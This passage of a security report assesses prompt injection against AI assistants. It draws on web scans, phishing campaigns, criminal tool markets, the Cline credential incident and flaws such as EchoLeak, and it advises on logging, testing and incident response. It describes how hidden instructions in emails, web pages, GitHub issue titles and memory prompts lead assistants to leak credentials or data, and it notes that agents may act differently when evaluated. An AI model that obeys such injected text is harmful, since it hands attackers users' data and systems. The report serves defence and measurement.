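- Confirmed loss: an identifiable victim lost money, data or control of a system because an assistant followed them.

An agent that deletes a company's files through its own mistake fits none of these grades, because nobody injected an instruction.

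### Injected text on the public web

Google's *AI threats in the wild*, published in April 2026 by Thomas Brunner, Yu-Han Liu and Moni Pande, reports a search of the public web. The search used Common Crawl, an archive that releases monthly snapshots of 2 to 3 billion pages from the English-speaking web. The archive leaves out pages behind a login and sites that forbid automated copying, so it contains little social media.

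A program first searched the pages for phrases common in prompt injections. Google's Gemini model then classified each suspicious text by its purpose and by whether it belonged in the surrounding document, and people reviewed the results. Most of the early matches were harmless, because researchers and bloggers quote injections when they write about them.

Many of the remaining texts were pranks, such as an instruction to tweet like a bird. Some site owners asked AI systems to add useful context to summaries, and others asked them to promote their business over its competitors. Some tried to keep AI systems away, in one case by leading them to a page that never finished loading. Google classed two further groups as malicious. SecurityWeek's *Malicious AI Prompt Injection Attacks Increasing, but Sophistication Still Low* describes them as instructions to send credentials to an email address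 and instructions to delete all files on a user's machine.

Google found only a small number of attempts at theft, and the example it gave was a site owner's experiment. Google considered the deletion commands unlikely to work. It found no significant use of the more advanced methods researchers had published in 2025.

The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, a rate that would triple it in a year. But Google gives no counts, so the increase could have been from 5,000 texts to 6,600 or from 50 to 66, and a few hobbyists could account for the smaller increase.

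In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) counted injections on web pages. They searched for 3,963 phrases at 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites), about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 snapshot. After checking the matches, partly by hand, they confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages across 285 hosts. That is about one page in 124,000 and one host in 87,000.

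To study what the texts were for, they added 3,312 injections from Censys and Shodan, two services that scan the internet for connected machines. A text could have more than one aim:

| Aim | Texts | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupting an AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protecting personal information or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Revealing that a visitor is an AI | 3,096 | 245 |
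| Replacing the AI's task, for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promoting a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Extracting secrets or a system prompt | 13 | 10 |

Fewer than one text in 1,000 tried to steal anything. In 48 texts, job candidates tried to promote themselves, so David C's example of the doctored CV has real counterparts.

Website operators had placed 81% of the injections found in Common Crawl on their own sites, and the usual targets were programs that copy web content. Visitors' comments and posts accounted for only 220 injections, or 1.8%. This slightly eases the concern raised by Chen and colleagues that strangers can write on approved sites, but Common Crawl misses much of the social media where strangers do most of their writing.

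Khodayari and colleagues also gave 100 of the texts to 13 models, in four formats, and asked for a summary of each page. The models followed the injected text in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. The rate rose to 3.9% when the researchers reduced the page to plain text, which removes signs that a passage was hidden. The models had no tools, so the test did not measure how often harmful actions would follow. The researchers conclude that injection in web pages is "not yet a dominant threat" but deserves attention.

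Their figures are minimums, as they acknowledge, because a site can show one page to an AI agent and another to an archive. The search method also affects how crude the attacks look. Khodayari and colleagues report that 99% of the texts directly try to replace the model's task, but they had searched for phrases people use to do that. Google's search began in a similar way. Both searches could have missed a page worded like routine office business, as the email OpenAI reproduced was. The scans are therefore good evidence that crude injections are rare and mostly harmless, but weak evidence about skilled attackers.

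### From planted text to attempted attacks

Some pages have a more obviously criminal purpose. Forcepoint, which sells data-security software, published its own findings in the same week as Google. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that one page contained complete instructions for a PayPal payment, written for agents that can make payments. Another tried to direct payments to a donation link. Forcepoint saw the same templates on several domains and inferred that someone was using organised tools. But neither company found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign, and the article doesn't mention any agent making a payment.

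*Fooling AI Agents* (2026), by the security company Palo Alto Networks' research team, Unit 42, first reported another case, in which a scam page contained instructions meant to make AI systems that review advertisements approve it. An advertising company that relies on such a system is an organisation with an AI assistant, and the attacker had an ordinary commercial motive. Both this page and the payment instructions count as attempted attacks.

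Email is harder for outsiders to study, so most of the evidence comes from companies that sell protection for it. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes research that one of them, Barracuda, published on 7 October 2026. Barracuda analysed a phishing message aimed at both a person and the person's assistant. The message came from a public-sector domain and looked like internal correspondence. It carried a password-protected attachment for the person, with the password in the text, and hidden instructions that could make the assistant's summary present the message as legitimate or urgent.

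Unlike EchoLeak, this attack did not require the assistant to have access to any files or tools. The attacker only wanted it to recommend the message to its user. Even an assistant that the organisation had restricted to summarising could have helped with the phishing, much as in the bunq test.

Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was, and Mascellino does not mention any assistant that followed the instructions or any recipient who lost anything. The message is therefore evidence only of an attempted attack. Barracuda also described an invoice email with hidden instructions for an assistant to include an urgent change of a supplier's payment details in its summary, but Mascellino identifies no victim in that case either.

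The method also predates October. Barracuda's *Threat Spotlight* (2025) had reported malicious prompts in harmless-looking emails more than a year earlier. Barracuda has a commercial interest in the subject. It launched an email security product in June, which Help Net Security covers in *Barracuda introduces AI-powered email security with automated threat response* (2026).

OECD's *Over One Million Phishing Emails Evade AI Security via Text Salting* (2026), an AI-generated database entry, gives a much larger figure from Barracuda for phishing emails with hidden passages of harmless text. The passages make an email look more like ordinary mail to a filter, but they don't instruct an assistant to do anything, so counting these emails as prompt injections would greatly exaggerate the threat.

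### What criminals are selling

In August 2026, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for these attacks. The article relies on Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground*, which *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools* (Tarre, 2026) had covered on 30 July. The August reports are therefore not independent confirmation. Proofpoint, like Barracuda, sells email security.

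Proofpoint's researchers found sellers on closed criminal forums offering tools that generate emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages containing injected instructions. Subscriptions started at about $150 a month. The calendar tool is the most worrying for an organisation because a mail system may add an invitation to the calendar before the employee accepts it. An assistant that summarises the day's meetings could then process the attacker's text even if the employee has opened nothing.

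An advertisement for a tool does not show that the tool works. Proofpoint calls the methods experimental and does not report how many people bought the tools. It doubts whether an agent would process the text in one of the PDF files, because of where the tool had placed it. Proofpoint found preparation for attacks, which ranks below an attempt.

Proofpoint also attributes criminals' slow adoption of prompt injection to the money they still make by deceiving people directly, which gives them little incentive to learn a less reliable method. Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) likewise found that criminals mainly use AI to speed up routine work such as writing phishing messages. Sophos has seen more forum posts since January 2026 offering work to AI specialists, including prompt engineers. This is weak evidence of interest in attacking assistants, because criminals might hire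 prompt engineers to write better scams aimed at people. Rapid7 and Sophos, like Proofpoint, sell security products.

### The Cline incident

The best-documented incident with identifiable victims involved Cline, an open-source AI tool for programmers. Cline's developers work on GitHub, where anyone with an account can open an issue to report a problem. In December 2025, they set up an assistant based on Claude to examine new issues. The assistant could run commands on the temporary machine it ran on, and its instructions included each issue's title, exactly as the person who opened the issue had written it.

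Rizwan (2026), in *Post-mortem*, gives the company's account, and Adnan Khan's *Clinejection* (2026) gives that of the security researcher who found the flaw. Together they provide this sequence:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 December 2025 | Cline introduces the assistant |
| 1 January 2026 | Khan reports the flaw privately and gets no substantive reply, despite several reminders |
| 31 January to 3 February | Cline's nightly releases fail in an unusual way, which Khan later interprets as a sign of an intruder |
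| 9 February | Khan publishes the flaw, and Cline removes the assistant within 30 minutes |
| 10 February | An anonymous person tells Khan that he or she holds working Cline credentials, and Khan informs Cline |
| 11 February | Cline replies that it has replaced all its publishing credentials |
| 17 February | Someone uses an old credential to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line program |

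The assistant could not access the publishing credentials or change Cline's code. But the machine it ran on shared a store of temporary files with the process that built the nightly releases, and that process had the credentials. Anyone who could make the assistant run commands could plant files in the store and wait for the release process to use them.

The unauthorised version was available for about eight hours. It also installed the agent framework OpenClaw on the user's computer. According to The Hacker News (2026), the security firm StepSecurity counted about 4,000 downloads, and Microsoft noticed a small rise in OpenClaw installations that day. Rizwan reports that the release contained no malicious code and that nobody took any user data.

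The harm was therefore small, but the attacker could have published something much worse. Cline's more popular product, an extension for code editors, had 5 million installations by the company's count. Khan found that the credentials for the extension's test versions could also publish the normal version. Cline had replaced those credentials on 9 February. The credential for the command-line program remained valid because someone deleted the wrong one, and the management page then showed no active credentials.

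Cline lost control of a publishing credential and users received software they had not asked for, so the incident counts as a confirmed loss. The evidence that prompt injection caused it is strong but not complete. Khan showed on a copy of the project that the assistant followed injected instructions in every test. Rizwan gives the same explanation, but describes what an attacker could do and does not produce the issue the attacker used. Khan calls the assistant the "most obvious path" but says it is unclear how the intruder actually got in. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, an outside reconstruction, is more definite, concluding that the attacker found Khan's test before he published it and used the injection to steal the credentials. In a statement in the AI Incident Database, however, Khan denies having tested on Cline's own repository.

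Several ordinary failures made the attack possible, including an unanswered report, a shared file store and a botched credential replacement. But without the assistant, a stranger would have needed another way to run commands on Cline's systems. Rizwan writes that Cline had in effect given every GitHub user the ability to do so. David C advises imagining that the attacker can use the assistant's tools directly, which would have revealed this problem.

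Another attempt has since targeted coding agents. *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026) reports that on 22 October 2026 the firm Forever Security described a file in a Downloads folder with instructions meant to make Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, install a malicious package. The article also reports that, a week later, a tampered Claude Code extension was available for about 11 hours in the marketplace of the code editor Cursor. Users installed that compromised program themselves, so the case belongs with ordinary software attacks.

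Other widely reported cases remain demonstrations. In June 2026, researchers at Mozilla showed that a coding agent could give an attacker control of a programmer's computer by following the set-up steps of a malicious project. Help Net Security's *Mozilla warns of indirect prompt injection risk in AI coding agents* (2026) explains that the set-up steps fetched the malicious code from elsewhere, so the project itself contained none. The article reports no victims.

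### Many findings and few victims

Sceptics can argue that criminals have been slower to use prompt injection than researchers have been to demonstrate it. *The Summer of Johann* (Willison, 2025) describes how Rehberger published one report a day in August 2025 on flaws in tools such as ChatGPT, Cursor, Devin and GitHub Copilot. If criminals had adopted these methods as eagerly, there should be more victims by now. EchoLeak and ShadowLeak had no known victims. The two cryptocurrency losses in Nassi and colleagues' catalogue add little evidence of criminal adoption, since one happened in a public contest and the other began with an ordinary break-in.

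The security companies' reports add to the sceptics' case. Barracuda's and Proofpoint's 2026 reports describe messages and tools but no losses. Both companies would benefit commercially from describing a customer who lost money through prompt injection against an AI assistant, and they could do so without naming the customer.

A successful attack might go unnoticed. In Gray Swan's competition, attackers usually had to hide the harmful action from the user, and they still succeeded thousands of times. An organisation that records only which files an employee's account opened cannot tell whether the employee or a stranger's email prompted the assistant to open them. To find out, it would need a record of the text in the context window and of each tool call. In ShadowLeak, even the request that carried the data away came from the provider's servers rather than the organisation's own.

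The Cline case supports this reply. Khan noticed the suspicious failures because Cline's build records were public and he checked them regularly. After his warning, Cline audited its releases and told him that its users did not need to do anything. It learned that a credential was still active only after someone used it to publish software that anyone could inspect. If a company's systems were private, an outsider like Khan could not check its build records, and a thief who wanted to read its files would have no reason to publish anything.

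Secrecy cannot explain every unreported attack, though. A company that pays a false invoice will eventually hear from the supplier still waiting for the money, but it may never connect the loss with its assistant. In Barracuda's invoice example, an investigator would find a fraudulent email and an employee who acted on it, and would probably record an ordinary payment fraud. Nobody would have a reason to check what the assistant's summary had said. Data theft is easier to miss entirely, because the company still has its copy.

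The lack of known victims is therefore fairly good evidence that agents are not paying criminals on a large scale, but poor evidence about theft that goes unnoticed. There are no known victims partly because few organisations have let agents make payments unattended, so their absence will become less reassuring as more organisations do. For now, the threat is most immediate for software projects whose assistants process strangers' text and can run commands. For most office assistants, the published evidence consists of demonstrations and attempts. An organisation may still have good reason to restrict such an assistant, but it should base the decision on what the assistant could expose, not on claims of widespread criminal use.

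### Reporting that would settle the dispute

The companies that run assistants can best measure the threat because they can see both the text a model received and what it did next. They could publish how many outside messages and pages their assistants processed each month, how many contained malicious instructions, how many of those the assistants followed, and how many customers suffered losses. Email security firms could at least report injections per million messages. The significance of Barracuda's single campaign depends on whether it consisted of 20 emails or 2 million.

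Web scans would be more informative if researchers repeated them with the same phrases and published the counts each time. They could also visit a sample of sites twice, once as an ordinary browser and once as an AI agent, to find pages that show injections only to agents.

Incident investigators could routinely check whether an assistant had processed outside text before the harmful action. They could do this only if the organisation had kept that text, the assistant's answer and its tool calls. Suppose investigators examined 1,000 payment frauds with complete records at companies whose employees use mail assistants. If summaries altered by prompt injection had contributed to two of them, the sceptics would be right that criminals still do better by deceiving people directly. If such summaries had contributed to 100, prompt injection would already be a common cause of loss that companies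 had been recording as ordinary phishing.

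## Which routines of a security programme carry over

The routines of a security programme include keeping records, listing the organisation's systems, repairing flaws, hiring testers, training staff and vetting suppliers. Those that deal with access and records work much as before, because ordinary software still controls both. An investigator can find out what an assistant processed only if someone arranged beforehand to keep the records. Routines that assume a flaw behaves the same way every time need more change.

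### Recording what an assistant can read and do

Security teams keep an inventory of the organisation's computers and programs, since they cannot protect a system they have forgotten about. A typical entry gives the product, its version, its owner and where it runs. For an AI assistant, this omits most of what determines how much harm an injected instruction could do.

*Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2025) describes an attack that the security firm Zenity Labs reported in July 2025. Zenity copied a well-known agent that the consultancy McKinsey had built with Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for creating agents, and found that an email could make the copy reply with customer data from Salesforce, an online service for customer records. The article describes many security researchers' reports as overhyped but this one as sobering. Because Zenity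 attacked its own copy, the test does not show that the attack would have worked on McKinsey's agent.

An inventory entry for Zenity's copy would need at least four facts:

| What to record | Entry for Zenity's copy |
|---|---|
| Content the agent reads | Incoming email |
| Who can write that content | Anyone who can send it an email |
| Data it can reach | Customer records in Salesforce |
| Actions it can take | Replying by email |

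Together, the four rows show that a stranger could ask for customer records and receive them. The entry should also list the model, the person responsible for the agent, the account whose permissions the agent uses and any memory it keeps between sessions. The team has to update the entry whenever someone connects another tool.

The security team may not know about every assistant, because any employee can create an agent in Copilot Studio without writing code, as Tenable's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025) points out. Tenable, which sells security products, used a simple prompt injection to make such an agent leak credit card details and book a trip for $0. The 2025 survey of US states and territories measured only the use of generative AI, so it does not show how many of them know which assistants they have.

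The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend that organisations keep a registry of approved agents, each with its own identity, and regularly compare it with the agents that are running. An organisation's systems should refuse access to any agent not in the registry. This blocks even agents that the security team didn't know existed, but it doesn't catch an agent that runs under an employee's own login, because its requests look like the employee's.

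In threat modelling, the security team starts from the inventory and asks who might attack a system, what they would want and how they could get it. The team asks the same questions about an assistant, but the possible attackers include everyone who can write something the assistant will process, such as job applicants, suppliers and website visitors. The agencies suggest using the catalogues of AI attacks that OWASP and MITRE maintain.

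They also recommend System Theoretic Process Analysis, a method from safety engineering. Analysts start from the losses an organisation wants to avoid and look for interactions between components that could cause them. The method would suit an accounts department in which one agent summarises invoices and another schedules payments from the summaries, because a stranger's text can reach the payment system only through the two agents together.

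### Whether an injection counts as a vulnerability

When someone reports a flaw in ordinary software, the supplier decides whether it is a vulnerability, rates its severity and releases a fix. Suppliers have handled reports of prompt injection much less consistently.

The security engineer Aonan Guan tested a method he named Comment and Control on three agents that work on GitHub. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports that a stranger's comment or title could make the agents reveal credentials through GitHub itself. Two of the agents processed the text automatically. The third, GitHub's Copilot agent, did so only after someone assigned it the attacker's issue. All three suppliers confirmed the findings but classified them differently.

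Two flaws in Microsoft's Copilot assistants, EchoLeak and CoSnitch, received more conventional treatment. The security company Field Effect reports a severity score for EchoLeak. Researchers at the security firm Varonis found CoSnitch by questioning Copilot about its own safeguards, according to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*.

| Flaw | Supplier's decision | Public record |
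|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Microsoft accepted and repaired it | CVE entry, severity 9.3 out of 10 |
| CoSnitch | Microsoft accepted and repaired it | CVE entry, severity 8.8 out of 10 |
| Comment and Control, Anthropic's agent | Anthropic rated it critical and paid $100 | No CVE entry or advisory |
| Comment and Control, Google's agent | Google confirmed it and paid $1,337 | No CVE entry or advisory |
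| Comment and Control, GitHub's agent | GitHub called it a known architectural limitation and paid $500 | No CVE entry or advisory |

The rules of the public catalogue give some support to GitHub's answer. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), which took effect on 25 August 2026, define a vulnerability as a weakness that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. Behaviour with no effect on security should not count as a vulnerability, and in most cases the ability to get around an "inherently imperfect" detection method should not either.

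Under these rules, a text that Microsoft's classifier failed to flag would not normally get a catalogue entry, but an attack that used the text to take data from a mailbox would. GitHub therefore has a reason not to list every text its agent might follow. It has less reason to leave out Comment and Control, in which the attacker obtained credentials.

Microsoft also rates prompt injection by its effect. Under its published criteria, an injection is "critical" if the attacker can steal another user's data, or act with that user's privileges, without the user doing anything. If the user has to click something first, the rating falls to "important". Microsoft does not consider extracting a system prompt a vulnerability.

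This probably explains part of a dispute, described by the security company TecnetOne, over four problems that John Russell reported in Copilot. Microsoft declined all four, including a way to obtain the system prompt, as not meeting its criteria. Yet CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* lists a CVE entry from November 2026 for the product OpsTree REMS, whose chat assistant let logged-in users extract its system prompt. Two suppliers that report no known vulnerabilities may therefore mean different things.

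Some suppliers accept reports of problems that do not qualify as security vulnerabilities. For example, OpenAI launched a reward programme in March 2026 that covers injections which make a user's agent leak data or take a harmful action, provided the attack works at least 50% of the time (OpenAI, 2026).

That threshold saves OpenAI's staff from investigating results they cannot reproduce, but it excludes some serious attacks. The restructuring email that OpenAI published in the same month had a reported success rate of 50% and would only just qualify. An attack that works 10% of the time would not qualify, although sending it to 1,000 employees would produce about 100 successes.

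### What scores and catalogue entries leave out

The scores in the table come from CVSS, a standard scale from 0 to 10 based on how difficult an attack is and how much damage it can do. Security teams use the scores to decide what to repair first, and they can do the same for assistants. But CVSS has no field for how often an attack succeeds, so a text that works on 90% of attempts may get the same score as one that works on 5%.

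A customer also has to adjust a published severity score for its own systems, as it does with other software, but the adjustment matters more for an assistant. A flaw that exposes everything the assistant can search is a minor problem if the assistant can search only published brochures, and an emergency if it can search the board's papers.

A CVE entry mainly lists the affected versions and what customers should install. The entry for EchoLeak required no action from them. A warning would have been more useful for Comment and Control, but The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* reports that people using older versions of the agents received none. An organisation that relies on CVE entries to learn of flaws in its assistants will miss cases like this, so it also has to follow suppliers' release notes and researchers' reports.

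Entries are also a poor way to count prompt injection flaws. The catalogue has a separate class for weaknesses in how software builds a model's input. By November 2026, CIRCL had found only 29 vulnerabilities in that class, compared with the tens of thousands of records behind MITRE's 2025 ranking. Many injection flaws, including EchoLeak, belong to other classes. CVE Find's *CWE-1427 Detail* reproduces official advice that indirect injection may need a different class if the underlying mistake was trusting a third party's text.

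A working group of the CVE Program has drafted guidance on when flaws in AI products should receive a CVE entry. According to the CVE Board's minutes, the group believes most problems arise in applications rather than in the models they use. The chip maker Nvidia takes the same position in *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models*.

Recording vulnerabilities by product makes sense for repairs. A supplier can close an entry about a mail assistant that loads outside images, but an entry about a model that sometimes follows injected instructions might stay open forever. However, separate product entries can hide a shared cause. In Gray Swan's competition, one template worked against nine models, and a customer reading a separate entry for each affected product would not learn that the same text threatened all of them.

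### Blocking one text is not a patch

A good software patch removes a flaw, so that no input can exploit it. A supplier can close a prompt injection report without doing this, by making a model or filter reject only the text that the researcher sent.

The responses to Comment and Control were of this weaker kind. Guan told SecurityWeek that Google had added protective instructions to its agent's system prompt but left the agent's tools unchanged. Anthropic blocked one tool, though it could have restricted the agent to the few tools needed for a security review. Guan thinks the attack on Anthropic's agent would still work in principle with different text, but he did not attempt a full bypass after the fix. Microsoft's threat researchers separately found that another Anthropic product for GitHub could expose credentials when it processed untrusted text.

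Microsoft's fix for EchoLeak was stronger because it closed a way for data to leave, although Fortune (2025) reports that the company found more problems after its first attempt.

When a supplier says it has fixed a reported prompt injection attack, customers should ask what it changed. A reworded attack may still succeed if the supplier retrained a model or adjusted a filter, but rewording cannot restore a tool or credential that the supplier removed. Customers can then test the fix with 20 or 30 rewordings of the attack, because testing the original wording alone would not distinguish the two kinds of repair.

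### Why one clean test shows little

In a penetration test, an organisation pays specialists to attack its systems and report how they got in. Ordinary flaws usually produce the same result every time, so a tester who finds an SQL injection can demonstrate it again later.

Prompt injection is less predictable than traditional attacks. Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename* reports that an attack on a programming assistant did not succeed on every attempt, and mentions the model's randomness and possible protections as reasons. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that an agent may act differently even when the prompts appear identical. If an attack succeeds 5% of the time, a tester who tries it once has a 95% chance of missing it, and would need about 60 attempts to have a 95% chance of detecting it.

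Testers should therefore report an attack success rate and the number of attempts. When no attempt succeeds, they can still calculate how high the true rate might be. If it is p, the probability of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives a common upper limit:

highest plausible success rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Attempts, all unsuccessful | Highest plausible success rate |
|---|---|
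| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

The calculation holds only if the attempts are independent, and only for the attack and set-up that the testers used. The agencies point out that small changes in wording can alter the results of current security tests, so testers have to vary their texts as well as repeat them. They also have to adapt their attacks to the defence, as Nasr and colleagues showed.

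The organisation should also decide before the test what rate of successful attacks it will accept. It might accept that injected text distorts 1% of meeting summaries but refuse to release an assistant that sends even one customer file to an outsider. The testers should also count how many ordinary tasks the assistant completes, since an assistant that refuses every request would pass any security test.

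Pass-or-fail tests still suit controls written in ordinary code. A tester can check that the payment software refuses a refund of €51 when the limit is €50, and the result will not depend on the model. Ordinary web testing might also have found the weakness in Teams that EchoLeak exploited.

Most tests end too early to catch attacks that work through the assistant's memory. Chu reviewed 116 papers and found no benchmark that covered attacks that develop across sessions, although Chu classified the papers alone. Li and colleagues have since tested some of these attacks. An organisation can run a small test of this kind by having testers send the assistant a document on Monday and check its answers to unrelated questions later in the week.

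The agencies say that agents may change their behaviour during an evaluation, so even a careful test can give too favourable a result. The organisation also has to repeat the test when it changes the model, the system prompt or the tools.

### What to log

To detect an injection, organisations need to log more than which files were opened. David C advises logging enough to identify suspicious activity, which may include the model's full input and output as well as its tool calls.

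He expects attackers to need several attempts to get an attack right, so failed calls may reveal an attack in preparation. If a mail assistant with no access to payroll files tries to open one while summarising a stranger's message, ordinary software refuses the call and records it. Limits on access therefore help detect attacks as well as contain them, because every refusal is a possible warning. The team may get no warning if the attacker practised on another copy of the product. Models also make mistakes when no one is attacking them, so the team has to learn how many failed calls are normal.

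Help Net Security's *Microsoft details AI prompt abuse techniques targeting AI assistants* reports Microsoft's warning that attempts to reach or summarise sensitive information can go unnoticed without proper logs. Software on employees' devices is a poor substitute for those logs. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, reports that such software could not detect the data theft in Reprompt, the attack on the consumer version of Copilot. When an assistant runs on a supplier's servers, the customer can log only what the supplier makes available.

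The volume of logs is another problem. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners note that long chains of reasoning and large amounts of context produce huge, often repetitive logs. They recommend storage methods that save space without losing critical information. They also recommend preventing agents from writing to the logs and requiring a person to approve any request to delete log records. Otherwise, an attacker could use an injected instruction to make an agent delete the evidence.

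Complete logs also intrude on privacy. An employee may ask the assistant about an illness or a dispute with a manager, and its context window may contain other people's salaries and customers' complaints. Logging all this creates a second copy of some of the organisation's most sensitive text, which more people may be able to read and which an intruder would want.

An organisation can reduce the intrusion by keeping records of tool calls and of where each text came from for a long time, but deleting the full text after a few weeks and letting only investigators open it. However, text saved in an assistant's memory may not affect the assistant until after the organisation has deleted the original. The organisation could therefore keep the original text behind each saved entry for as long as the entry exists.

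### Responding to an attack

Incident responders usually contain an attack, preserve evidence, remove whatever the attacker left behind and then restore normal work. These steps also make sense for an attack on an assistant, but the usual first measures, resetting the employee's password and isolating the laptop, may achieve nothing because the attacker may never have had the password or access to the laptop.

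To contain an injection, responders have to disconnect the assistant's tools or switch the assistant off. They also have to revoke every credential it could use or expose, then check that the old ones no longer work. The Cline incident shows why this check matters.

Responders should preserve evidence before they clean anything. They need the text in the context window, the assistant's answer, its tool calls, its memory, the system prompt and the exact version of the model. A saved copy of the injected text may not reproduce the attack on the first try, so investigators should test it many times before concluding it was harmless.

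They then have to find every place where the text remains. If the original email stays in the mailbox, the assistant may retrieve it again later. If the assistant forwarded the text, colleagues may have copies in their mailboxes too.

An assistant's memory needs a separate check because companies already try to influence it. Microsoft found more than 50 different prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries, hidden behind website buttons that offered an AI summary. Clicking a button gave the assistant an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it first. These prompts were promotional, but a criminal could use the same method to make an assistant trust a false supplier. Microsoft has added protections to Copilot and could no longer reproduce some of the behaviour that others had reported.

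The agencies recommend keeping earlier versions of an agent so that the organisation can return to one that worked properly. If injected text has entered the assistant's memory, the organisation can restore a copy saved before the text arrived. The assistant loses any legitimate notes it has saved since that copy, so more frequent copies reduce the loss. Restoring an earlier version does not recall emails the assistant has already sent, and the organisation still has to warn the recipients.

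### What staff training can do

Security courses teach employees to notice suspicious messages, but employees cannot notice an instruction that is not visible. TechRadar's *Microsoft Copilot could have been hacked by some very low-tech methods* describes attacks on Copilot that used characters computers process but do not display. In demonstrations for Microsoft, researchers extracted sales figures and login codes. They recommended that Copilot stop interpreting these characters, a change that would protect every user without training.

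Training can still help employees decide what to give the assistant. They can learn not to ask it to process a stranger's document in a session that also contains confidential files, and to be wary of website buttons that open their assistant with a prewritten request.

The other is deciding whether to act on the answer. In the bunq test, the phishing message appeared in the bank's own app, where a customer who had learned to distrust emails might have believed it. Employees should treat an assistant's answer as they would an email, confirming any new payment details through a known telephone number and never logging in through a link in the answer. They should also report answers that mention a task they did not request.

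David C is more concerned with developers, security teams and the people who accept risks on the organisation's behalf, all of whom need to know that some risk will remain. He writes that many courses on building AI systems cover prompt injection but some do not. His advice follows a baseline standard for AI security from the European standards body ETSI. Employees who can build agents without writing code need the same lesson as developers. The Five Eyes agencies also recommend training, but neither they nor David C gives figures for how much it reduces successful attacks.

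### Suppliers and responsibility for losses

Organisations usually check a supplier before they sign a contract and then once a year. The agencies recommend adding a software bill of materials, a list of a product's components. For an assistant, the list works only if it includes the model and stays current. Tenable's advisory on the filename attack names the model and the versions of the programming assistant and the editor it ran in, because the result could depend on any of the three.

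A supplier can replace the model on its own servers without the customer doing anything. This is convenient when the change repairs a flaw, as with EchoLeak, but it can also make the customer's test results outdated. A company that had tested its assistant on Claude Mythos Preview and then automatically received the less resistant Mythos 5 might not have known that it needed to test again.

Customers should therefore seek a contract that gives them notice before the model changes, time to test the new one, access to logs of what the assistant processed, and a warning about serious injection flaws even when no CVE entry exists. They might not require these terms from other software suppliers. A small customer may be unable to negotiate any of them with a large supplier, but it can still run a fixed set of its own tests every week and look for sudden changes in the results.

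Responsibility for a loss is harder to settle. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners tell organisations to define legal accountability and ownership of risks in their policies, but do not say how customer and supplier should divide the cost. One reasonable starting point is to ask who could have prevented the loss:

- For EchoLeak, only Microsoft could have repaired the filter and the list of permitted sites.
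- For an agent like Zenity's copy, the customer chose to connect incoming email, customer records and automatic replies.
- For Comment and Control, the suppliers gave the agents powerful tools, and the users ran them where they could reach valuable credentials.

A contract may divide the cost differently. If it caps the supplier's liability at a year's fees of €20,000 and an attack costs the customer €500,000, the customer bears at least €480,000 even if the supplier was entirely at fault, unless the law overrides the cap or an insurer pays. The customer should know how much of a loss it would bear before deciding what the assistant may access.

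### How each routine transfers

| Routine | Carries over unchanged | Needs changing | Fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Listing every system and its owner | Record what the assistant reads, who can write it, what data it reaches and what it can do | Listing only the product and version |
| Threat modelling | Asking who might attack, why and how | Count every author of outside text as a possible attacker | Reviewing each agent or permission alone |
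| Vulnerability reports and scores | Private reporting, and rating by harm | Add success rates and watch sources other than CVE | Treating the absence of a CVE entry as safety |
| Patching | Removing a tool, a credential or a route for data | Retest with many wordings | Blocking only the reported text |
| Penetration testing | Pass or fail for controls in ordinary code | Repeat and adapt attacks, and report success rates | One clean attempt as proof of security |
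| Monitoring | Recording access and refused actions | Log inputs, outputs and tool calls, with limits on who can read them | Relying on employees' devices to detect theft |
| Incident response | Contain, preserve, remove, restore | Disconnect tools, and check memory and stored messages | Resetting a password and isolating a laptop as the whole response |
| Staff training | Confirming payments and logins independently | Teach doubt about the assistant's answers, and train the people who build agents | Expecting users to spot invisible text |
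| Supplier management | Checks before purchase and written responsibilities | Require notice of model changes, and test again after each | An annual review of a model that changes in between |
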